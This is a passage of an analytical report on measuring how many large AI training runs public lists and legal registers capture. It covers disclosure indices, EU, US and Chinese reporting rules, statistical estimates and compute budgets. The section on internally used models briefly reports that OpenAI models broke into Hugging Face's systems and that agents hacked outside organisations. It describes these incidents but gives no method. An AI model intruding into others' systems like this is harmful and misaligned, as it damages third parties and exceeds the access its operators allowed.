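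A second project, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures disclosure directly. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each kind of information a company adequately disclosed. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025.

Training compute was among the subjects on which the companies disclosed least. On average, they met 26% of the nine compute indicators. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, met all nine. DeepSeek met four, AI21 Labs and Meta two each, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI one each. Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI met none. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount of compute in the final training run, which is the most important indicator for counting runs.

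Those two disclosures help little in counting the largest runs. IBM put the final pre-training run for its Granite 3 8B model at $2 million, while Anthropic's chief executive put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at tens of millions of dollars. Wan and colleagues note that developers reveal the least about the models thought to have used the most compute. A list built from disclosed totals would therefore omit large runs more often than small ones, and would probably cover an even smaller share of total compute than of runs.

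The fall from 58 to 40.69 overstates the change in companies' behaviour, because the test also changed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and 9 stayed the same. Wan and colleagues also made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). When a company didn't submit a report, the researchers compiled one from public sources. These reports scored about half as high as the companies' own, partly because a company can use its report to disclose information that wasn't public before.

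Of the nine companies that appear in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, so the average for the nine fell by only five or six points. The two editions used different sets of indicators, which limits even this comparison.

Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that its model took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

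Wan and colleagues also count Meta as disclosing less about its hardware, because it used to give the number of chips (16,000 A100s) and now gives only the type of chip and the total chip-hours. But the newer disclosure is more useful for counting runs, because total compute can't be estimated from the number of chips alone. Meta reported 7.38 million H100-hours for Llama 4, which at 40% utilisation is about 10^25 FLOP across the models covered.

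Google told the researchers that disclosing a model's training FLOP together with its parameter count and details of its architecture and training data could reveal the company's approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Google's objection was to disclosing these details together, but counting runs requires only the total FLOP, or even just a statement that a run was above 10^25 FLOP. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main product is one of the largest models.

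### Why totals for past years change

A count of models from a past year can keep growing long after the year ends. For 2025, the PDF version of the AI Index chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 50 notable US models and 30 Chinese ones, while the web version gives 59 and 35.

The web page doesn't explain the difference. The PDF uses a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026 and warns that Epoch AI continually adds new and older models, so yearly totals may not match those in the previous edition. The web page most likely uses a later copy, but Stanford HAI does not confirm this. If so, changes to the database alone raised the US total for 2025 by 18%.

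Comparing figures from different editions can make a decline look like growth. The 2026 chapter, which counts both years from the same copy of the database, reports that releases fell in every major region from 2024 to 2025. The Next Web (2026), however, reported that the US total had grown modestly in 2025 and that China's had doubled from 15. Fudan University gives 2024 counts of 40 US models and 15 Chinese ones, apparently from the previous edition, and the 2025 counts of 50 and 30 are higher than those.

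For that to be true, the newer copy must contain more than 50 US models and more than 30 Chinese ones for 2024. That would mean the US total for that year rose by at least a quarter between editions and the Chinese total more than doubled. Late additions are the obvious cause, though changes in how Epoch AI judges notability could have contributed. Researchers comparing years should recount all of them from one copy of the database and treat the latest year as incomplete.

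### Producing a documented-run count

A count that someone else can check and repeat needs the following steps.

1. **Choose the list and save a copy.** For Epoch AI's database, use the file of all models or of large-scale models, not the notable subset. Record which file it was.
2. **State the threshold and what counts as one run.** Merge entries that share an original training run, or say that the count is of models.
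3. **Apply the confidence band.** Divide each estimate by the factor for its label, and multiply it by the same factor. If the lower result is above the threshold, the run is clearly in. If only the higher result is above it, the run is possible. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a "Confident" estimate of 4 × 10^25 is clearly in, because a third of it is still 1.3 × 10^25. A "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 is only possible, and so is a "Likely" estimate of 9 × 10^25.
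4. **Give two dates.** One is the date of the file and the other is the latest release date that the count covers. Ending the count six months or so before the date of the file leaves time for less prominent models to appear.
5. **Separate disclosed totals from inferred ones.** Report how many totals came from developers, how many the researcher calculated from published details such as parameters or chip-hours, and how many rest on benchmark scores or weaker evidence.

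Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses its own labels, so the third step can't be applied exactly, but the result can be reported in the same form. As of mid-2025, there were 33 documented models at or above 10^25 FLOP, of which 9 had high-precision estimates, 14 had low-precision estimates and 10 had speculative estimates. Another 22 models may have reached the threshold. One developer had reported a total, and some entries may come from the same original training run.

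## Counting training runs from legal registers

When developers have a legal duty to report, a regulator can demand figures they no longer publish and fine them if the figures are false. But none of the EU, the United States and China currently publishes a count of training runs above a threshold. Some authorities collect information on large models but keep it confidential, while others publish lists of something other than training runs.

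### Notifications to the European Commission

Providers have two weeks to notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP, and that period can start before training begins. Because providers reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before they start its large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, because later stages of training can take the model over the threshold. The Commission may therefore know about a run months before the public does.

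Each notification should give the training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. The second digit adds little information because the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. Even a rough total from the developer would improve on most public evidence, since only one of the 33 totals on Epoch AI's list came directly from a developer.

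The Commission's lifecycle rule also suits a count of runs, because ten updated releases from one original run should produce only one entry.

The number of notifications would differ from the number of completed runs, because providers may abandon runs they have already reported. The number of classified models would differ from both. The law's text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harms specific to the most capable models) despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the model loses its classification. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

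Suppose providers notify 30 runs above 10^25 FLOP and abandon two of them. The Commission accepts the arguments for leaving three of the remaining 28 models off its list, and designates one smaller model. The list would then have 26 models, 25 of them above the threshold, although providers completed 28 runs above it.

The Act requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, but Article 52 sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, 16 months after the notification duty began, there is no sign of an official list or an official total for notifications, so the public has no entries to count.

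Even a complete Commission list would be hard to compare with Epoch AI's, because providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The newest of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list date from mid-2025, so nearly all 33 could be missing from the Commission's list without any provider breaking the law. Until August 2027, a fair comparison should include only models that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025.

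### What enforcement has added

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines, demand documents, test models and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also impose them for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

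The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Cornelißen puts the number of recipients at more than 30, but this is a count of companies, and some may have no model above 10^25 FLOP.

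The Commission has not published the names of the recipients, and accounts differ on who they were. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. Cornelißen reports that the requests went mainly to companies without informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

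The requests could still improve coverage, because a company that failed to notify the AI Office of a model now risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to models it has missed.

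Checking a declared figure is a different task from finding a missing model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

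Outsiders have been able to calculate one coverage figure under the Act because every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin looked for these summaries. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 found and 20 apparently missing, or 66% coverage. The count excludes models whose providers have until 2027 to publish them.

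That percentage depends on judgements about what counts as a separate model. Google covers whole families of models in one document. OpenAI published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, and AIAL was unsure whether Sol needed its own. If five of the 20 summaries counted as missing were not required, coverage would be 72%. AIAL also found some summaries only by accident, so it may have overlooked others. It found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

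The 66% figure is also weak evidence about the largest runs, because the duty to publish a summary applies to general-purpose models trained with roughly 10^23 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the notification threshold.

### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the cases raised doubts about the reach of the EU AI Act. If the Act does not cover models that stay inside a company, the EU register will omit their training runs even if providers comply fully.

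The argument against coverage starts with the Act's definitions. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. It defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. On this reading, a company that never supplies its model to anyone is not its provider and has nothing to notify. Huxiu's commentary concludes that OpenAI's internal model fell outside these definitions, though it accepts that the law leaves room for interpretation.

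Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, weighs the arguments for and against the Act covering internal use and concludes that it arguably covers much of it. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. A company that gives its European engineers an in-house coding assistant would arguably meet this definition. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system enters use, and also systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On Pistillo's reading, neither exemption covers an assistant that staff already use for ordinary work.

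The weak point in this argument, for counting training runs, is that the Act treats systems and models differently. The own-use wording applies to systems, the working products that companies build from models. The duty to notify applies to models, for which the Act refers only to placing on the market. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, acknowledges that it remains uncertain how the Act applies to general-purpose models used internally.

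The European Commission takes a middle position, treating a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others, or in ones that affect people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that screens requests from European customers would probably qualify, while one that only helps researchers in California write experimental code probably would not. The Commission's interpretation is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

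The gap is narrower for models a company intends to release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before launching it, but under the current rules the Commission should learn of such a model before training starts. The main problem is runs that a company never expects to turn into a product.

A coverage figure based on EU notifications needs a clear denominator. Suppose developers worldwide complete 40 runs above 10^25 FLOP in a year, 30 of the resulting models reach the EU market, and providers notify the Commission of 27 of those. The notifications cover 90% of the models on the EU market but 68% of the world's runs. The first figure measures compliance with the law, and the second measures how much the Commission knows about large runs.

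### United States

The United States briefly imposed a reporting duty that was much closer to a register of runs. Under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about current or planned training runs above 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The duty applied whether or not the company released the model.

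In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports that would also cover runs planned for the next six months. It never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The reporting duty ended just as runs of that size began to appear, and it produced no public count.

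State laws now impose the main binding duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The report must include the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not the training compute. No official list of these reports exists. A researcher could collect them from developers' websites, but would still need another source to confirm that each model was above the threshold.

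SB 53 also covers models that companies use internally. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and they describe risks rather than training runs, so even an official who read all of them might not be able to count the models.

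New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. After amendments in 2026, they must also file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, identifying the company and its owners. These statements would allow a count of large developers but not of training runs, because each company would appear once regardless of how many large runs it had done.

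Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Huxiu's commentary, the law covers development as well as deployment and requires annual third-party audits. However, its main disclosure duties apply when a company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Auditors might see training runs that the public cannot, but the disclosures required by Illinois, California and New York do not amount to a register of runs.

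A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, argues that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department's use of export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July supports this argument. The government may therefore know a lot about the newest models. However, The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate a coverage figure.

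*The strongest AI bills yet*, from the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which should leave an official record of every lawful release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could also learn about unreleased models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

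### China

China publishes the longest official list, but it lists services, not training runs. Since August 2023, companies have had to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to the regulator, 748 services had completed this process by 31 December 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. Another 435 applications had completed a simpler local registration for products that rely on a model already on file. Both totals have probably grown since.

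The published entries list the service, company, province and a date, but not training compute. One large model can support many services, and a small model behind a specialised chatbot needs its own filing. In 2025 the list grew by 446 services, while Stanford HAI counted 30 or 35 notable Chinese models for that year, depending on the version. That is 13 to 15 filings per notable model.

The rules also exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public in mainland China. A company could train a very large model for its own use, or only for customers abroad, without adding a filing. The filings are more useful as a list of companies to investigate. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar developer there can look for technical papers, benchmark results or chip purchases that might indicate a large run.

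### Coverage figures that each source could support

| Source | What the public can count | Coverage figure it could support |
|---|---|---|
| EU notifications | Nothing so far | Share of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market that providers have notified |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | Nothing so far | Share of documented large models that the Commission has classified |
| EU training-data summaries | Summaries on providers' websites | Share of general-purpose models with a summary, about 66% in August 2026 |
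| US executive order of 2023 | Nothing, and the duty has ended | Share of US runs above 10^26 operations, including unreleased models |
| California's SB 53 | Transparency reports on developers' websites | Share of deployed models above 10^26 operations with a report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing until 2027 | Share of large developers that have filed a statement |
| Illinois law | Not yet clear | Share of deployed frontier models with the required disclosures |
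| US voluntary framework | Nothing | None while its terms and participants are secret |
| China's filing system | 748 services at the end of 2025 | Share of public generative AI services that companies have filed |

The SB 53 figure is the most practical one for outsiders to calculate now. A researcher could list the documented models above 10^26 FLOP that developers deployed in 2026 and check which ones the developers published transparency reports for. If 12 of 15 had reports, coverage would be 80% of documented deployed models. This calculation would omit any run that doesn't appear in public documents.

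### Confidential reports and public counts

Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. A notification filed before training starts reveals a product plan, and the amount of compute lets competitors roughly estimate its cost. Thieves or hostile governments could also use a public entry to identify an unreleased model worth stealing. Under the text reproduced in EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*, officials must keep the technical documentation they obtain confidential, including any trade secrets. Companies may also be more open with a regulator that keeps their plans private.

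Secrecy, though, prevents outsiders from telling whether the regulator is well informed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company blog post. After a separate incident, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had complied without knowing the date.

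Confidential reporting also leaves companies with considerable control over what regulators see. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still decide which safety judgements are relevant enough to disclose, and proposes a public classification that the AI Office would control. The paper is about safety decisions rather than compute, but a common public format would also help with counts of runs, because outsiders could compare companies and years without relying on each company's own categories.

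Publishing counts would avoid most of the harm that companies fear. Competitors could not learn any model's design, location or release date from the total number of runs above 10^25 FLOP in a year. But if only one run exceeded 10^27 FLOP in a quarter, they might guess whose it was. A regulator could reduce that risk by publishing annual totals in broad bands after a delay of about six months, and by merging any band that contains only one or two runs into a neighbouring one.

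From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, using anonymised and combined information. The state could report the number of frontier models in the same way if it first required developers to declare them.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for models already on the market, because their names are public and the AI Act requires a list of those with systemic risk. The Commission could publish their names without exact compute figures. It makes sense to publish only totals for unreleased models.

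The most useful totals would separate runs that providers reported from those that the regulator discovered on its own. If providers reported 24 runs in a year and officials discovered another six that should have been reported, providers reported at most 80% of the runs they were required to, and a smaller share if officials missed any. If the regulator published only the combined total of 30, outsiders couldn't tell that providers had failed to report a fifth of them.

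## Estimating the training runs that no list contains

Public documents and legal registers both leave out some training runs, so measuring coverage requires an estimate of how many are missing. Researchers can compare two lists, check whether a developer has more computing power than its known work requires, or extrapolate from past counts. The results differ widely, mainly because two of these methods can't detect runs that developers keep secret.

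### Why runs go missing

The biggest gap is probably models that developers keep for their own use. Epoch AI works from public documents, so its database can't include secret runs. Its May 2025 view that the largest models were likely to be public and the missing ones mostly smaller now looks doubtful. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the company. An Anthropic mathematician used one unreleased model, a research version of Claude, to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

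The article doesn't show how many runs are missing. A much stronger model may come from a new training run, or from more reinforcement learning on a model already on the list, which would add nothing to a count of original runs. Mills gives no training compute for any of the models, so readers can't tell from the article whether they exceed a threshold. Some of the models may also be released later, which would lower coverage for a few months, but a model that is never released may stay off public lists permanently.

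Other runs never produce a finished model. Developers abandon some large runs partway and carry out many small ones to test ideas. A count of runs should include any abandoned run that had already passed 10^25 FLOP, even though a count of models would not.

Military and intelligence agencies have reasons to keep their training runs secret, and public information gives no good basis for estimating how many large runs they have carried out. No hidden AI supercomputer has been discovered, but this is only weak evidence that there are no secret runs, since a government could train a model in a publicly known data centre.

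A developer can also misreport a run. If it reports a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP as four runs of 7.5 × 10^24, the number of registered runs above 10^25 falls by one, although a register that also records smaller runs would still contain all the compute. If it understates the total instead, the register will be missing some of the compute. Accidental omissions tend to involve obscure models, but companies have the most reason to hide the runs that regulators most want to know about. A few evasions could therefore reduce compute-weighted coverage much more than coverage by count.

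Training spread over several sites can cause similar errors without any intent to deceive. Someone who infers runs from activity at data centres might count one run several times, or judge each part to be below the threshold. Such training may become more common. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, so developers may use more chips at once, and some runs could need more than one site.

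### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists who can't count every fish in a lake catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake. This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists:

*total = n1 × n2 ÷ m*

Here *n1* and *n2* are the numbers of runs on the two lists, and *m* is the number on both.

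In an invented example, a public list has 60 runs above a threshold, an official register has 40, and 32 runs are on both. The public list includes 32 of the 40 registered runs, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all runs, the total is 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75. Together the lists contain 68 different runs (60 + 40 − 32), so they cover about 91% of the total (68 ÷ 75).

The standard error of this estimate is about four runs, which gives a 95% range of roughly 68 to 83 runs for the total and 82% to 100% for coverage. The total can't be lower than 68 because that many runs have already been found.

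If there are also 25 secret runs that could never have appeared on either list, the two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the formula still gives 75. But the true total is 100, and true coverage is 68%. Even the top of the 95% range is 17 runs too low, because the range allows only for chance in which findable runs each list includes.

The formula relies on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same population, with the same threshold, dates and definition of a run.
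- The person comparing the lists matches their entries correctly.
- Being on one list doesn't make a run more or less likely to be on the other.
- Every run has the same chance of appearing on at least one of the lists.

All four conditions are hard to meet for training runs. Epoch AI and the Commission count different computation toward a run's size, and the EU register may lack many older models until August 2027. Matching entries is difficult because a developer may notify the Commission months before the model has a public name. In the example, missing four matches would raise the estimated total from 75 to 86.

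The last two assumptions cause the most trouble, because prominent models tend to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither. Suppose there are 100 runs. Fifty are prominent, each with a 90% chance of appearing on each list, and fifty are obscure, each with a 10% chance. On average, each list will contain 50 runs and 41 will be on both, so the formula gives a total of about 61. The two lists together contain 59 runs, so coverage appears to be 97% when it is actually 59%, even though every run had some chance of being listed.

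The estimated total can also be too high. If a Chinese developer publishes papers but offers nothing in the EU, its runs will be on the public list but never on the EU register, which shrinks the overlap and raises the estimate. An analyst can reduce this error by making separate estimates for companies that sell in the EU and those that don't. A third list would help show whether the lists depend on each other, but no number of lists would reveal a run that had no chance of appearing on any of them.

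For now, outsiders can't apply the method to the EU register, because its entries aren't public. Comparing two public lists is a poor substitute, because Stanford HAI's AI Index uses Epoch AI's data, so nearly all its models would match and the formula would suggest almost complete coverage. The AI Office could compare its confidential notifications with Epoch AI's database and publish only the resulting estimate. Once both lists covered the same population, that estimate would be best read as a minimum for the number of runs.

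### Checking a developer's compute budget

Even a secret training run needs chips, so the compute-budget check looks for unlisted runs in a developer's total compute use. It starts with all the compute the developer used in a year, subtracts the amount it needed to serve customers and train its known models, and examines the remainder.

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five large developers were using in December 2025.

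| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The evidence for OpenAI is unusually good because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers used Nvidia's sales mix to convert that figure into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

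In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) studied three companies to find out how much of a developer's research compute goes to known models. A final training run is the one that produces a released model.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
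| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, which can include training models the company never releases. The share is below a quarter at all three companies, but the estimates are rough, and only OpenAI is among the developers with the most compute.

These figures allow an approximate check on OpenAI for 2025. Its compute grew from about 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over the year, which averages about 900,000 if it grew at a constant percentage rate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users. The calculation below assumes that final training runs took 10% of research compute, as in 2024.

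| Step | H100-equivalents in use for one year |
|---|---|
| Average compute in 2025 | 900,000 |
| Serving users | −450,000 |
| Final runs of released models | −45,000 |
| Remainder | 405,000 |

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s for a year, so the remaining compute would be enough for about 50 such runs. At 20% utilisation, it would be enough for about 25. Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that OpenAI used all its remaining research compute for large unlisted runs and none for small experiments. The real number is probably far lower, but the public data don't show how much lower.

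The inputs are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is wide enough to move the ceiling by nearly 20 runs at 40% utilisation. Including the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models could change the totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by another 10–25%. The split between research and serving varies too. Epoch AI cites reporting that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion, about 60% of its $6.8 billion compute bill, on training its models.

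Denain and Wu measured spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If utilisation is 40% in final runs and 20% in other research, final runs that take 10% of the spending account for 18% of the FLOP. A bigger research budget also doesn't imply a bigger final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final run than in GPT-4.5's, even though its annual spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

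The check is more informative for small developers. MiniMax spent about $109 million on research compute other than final runs. At $2.25 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu use for most training, that would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for four unlisted runs of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26. At the lowest price and highest utilisation in those ranges, the total is about 9 × 10^25, just short of 10^26. Training with 8-bit numbers could push the total above 10^26, so the check makes an unlisted run of that size unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

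Most of the world's AI compute is outside this check. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only large US-based developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the same five developers together probably use less than half of the world total. If 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, nearly 10 million were in use elsewhere. Much of that compute probably went to smaller language-model companies, recommendation systems and models for images, biology or robotics. But less than 0.1% of it would be enough for a year-long training run of 10^26 FLOP.

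The remainder is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. A regulator could make the remainder much smaller by asking each developer to report its ten largest computing jobs of the year, whether or not they led to a model.

### Forecasts of how many models will pass each threshold

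Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above several thresholds up to 2028. They projected that total AI compute would grow by a median of 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs to get a median and a 90% range.

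| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run is much steadier, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

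Counts so far roughly fit the forecast. Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, close to 34, the midpoint between the forecasts for the end of 2024 (23) and the end of 2025 (45). Epoch AI has named three models above 10^26 FLOP, which is at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025, but it has published no newer list by threshold. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 such models by the start of 2027, slightly more than the 24 in the table. The two forecasts are not independent, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's notable models.

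Kumar and Manning also tested their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90% ranges. But they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, so the test shows only that it can reproduce those years. Their assumption that 40% of AI compute goes to training released models is also questionable. At OpenAI, final training runs took only about 10% of research spending in 2024, and research was only part of the company's compute. If the true share is lower or falls faster than they assumed, the forecasts may be too high.

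However, Kumar and Manning regard their medians as a lower bound because their data leave out models that aren't notable. The undercount is small near the frontier and grows further below it. Epoch AI warns that its similar forecast could be too low by a factor of four or more at thresholds 100 to 1,000 times below the largest runs. Leading models are now trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, so the EU threshold of 10^25 is now in that range. The number of released models above it could therefore be well over the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026.

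### Choosing an estimate and stating its uncertainty

The forecast by Kumar and Manning is the best available denominator for calculating what share of released models above 10^26 FLOP a list covers. Its range matters more than its median. If the total is between 12 and 38 at the end of 2026, a list with 10 of those models covers between 26% and 83% of them. A new count of released models should replace the forecast once one is available, and a new count is already needed for models above 10^25 FLOP.

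The compute-budget check deserves the most weight for unreleased runs because it works even if nobody has published or registered them. It gives an upper limit, so it makes sense to report the result as "room for up to 25 to 50 runs", along with the assumed utilisation, rather than as a count of hidden runs. Adding that limit to the denominator would be wrong because it would treat all those runs as if they had happened.

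A coverage figure can show how much it depends on the unknown number of unreleased models. For example, if a list contains 90% of the released models above a threshold and no unreleased ones, its share of all models above that threshold falls as the number of unreleased ones rises.

| Unreleased runs for every ten released models | Coverage of all runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 60% |
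| 10 | 45% |

Public evidence can't rule out even the last row. In 2025, OpenAI alone had enough compute for more unlisted runs of 10^26 FLOP than the 3 to 11 released models that Kumar and Manning forecast worldwide by the end of that year. Until developers or regulators disclose the number of large unreleased runs, the 90% should be labeled "of released models".

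## Counting chips and tracing them to owners and sites

The compute-budget check depends on knowing how many AI chips exist and who has them. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the designers have sold, then estimates how many each owner has, and then looks for the sites where they are installed. Each step accounts for fewer chips than the one before.

### Chips sold

No public record lists AI chips one by one, so Epoch AI starts its count from the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing hardware. It divides that revenue among Nvidia's chip models, mostly using what executives say when they announce results, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

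The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. With prices that vary by year, the model gives 4.3 million.

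For the newer Blackwell generation, Huang's slide showed 6 million, but that figure counts each chip twice because each contains two pieces of silicon. The comparable figure is 3 million, and Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The model's total of 6.84 million Hopper and Blackwell chips is close to Nvidia's 7 million because its errors for the two generations nearly cancel out. In computing power, the model is about 7% below Nvidia's figures, because it undercounts Blackwell chips and each of those equals about 2.5 H100s.

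The other designers disclose less.

- **AMD** combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors when it reports revenue. It said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters Epoch AI has to estimate their share.
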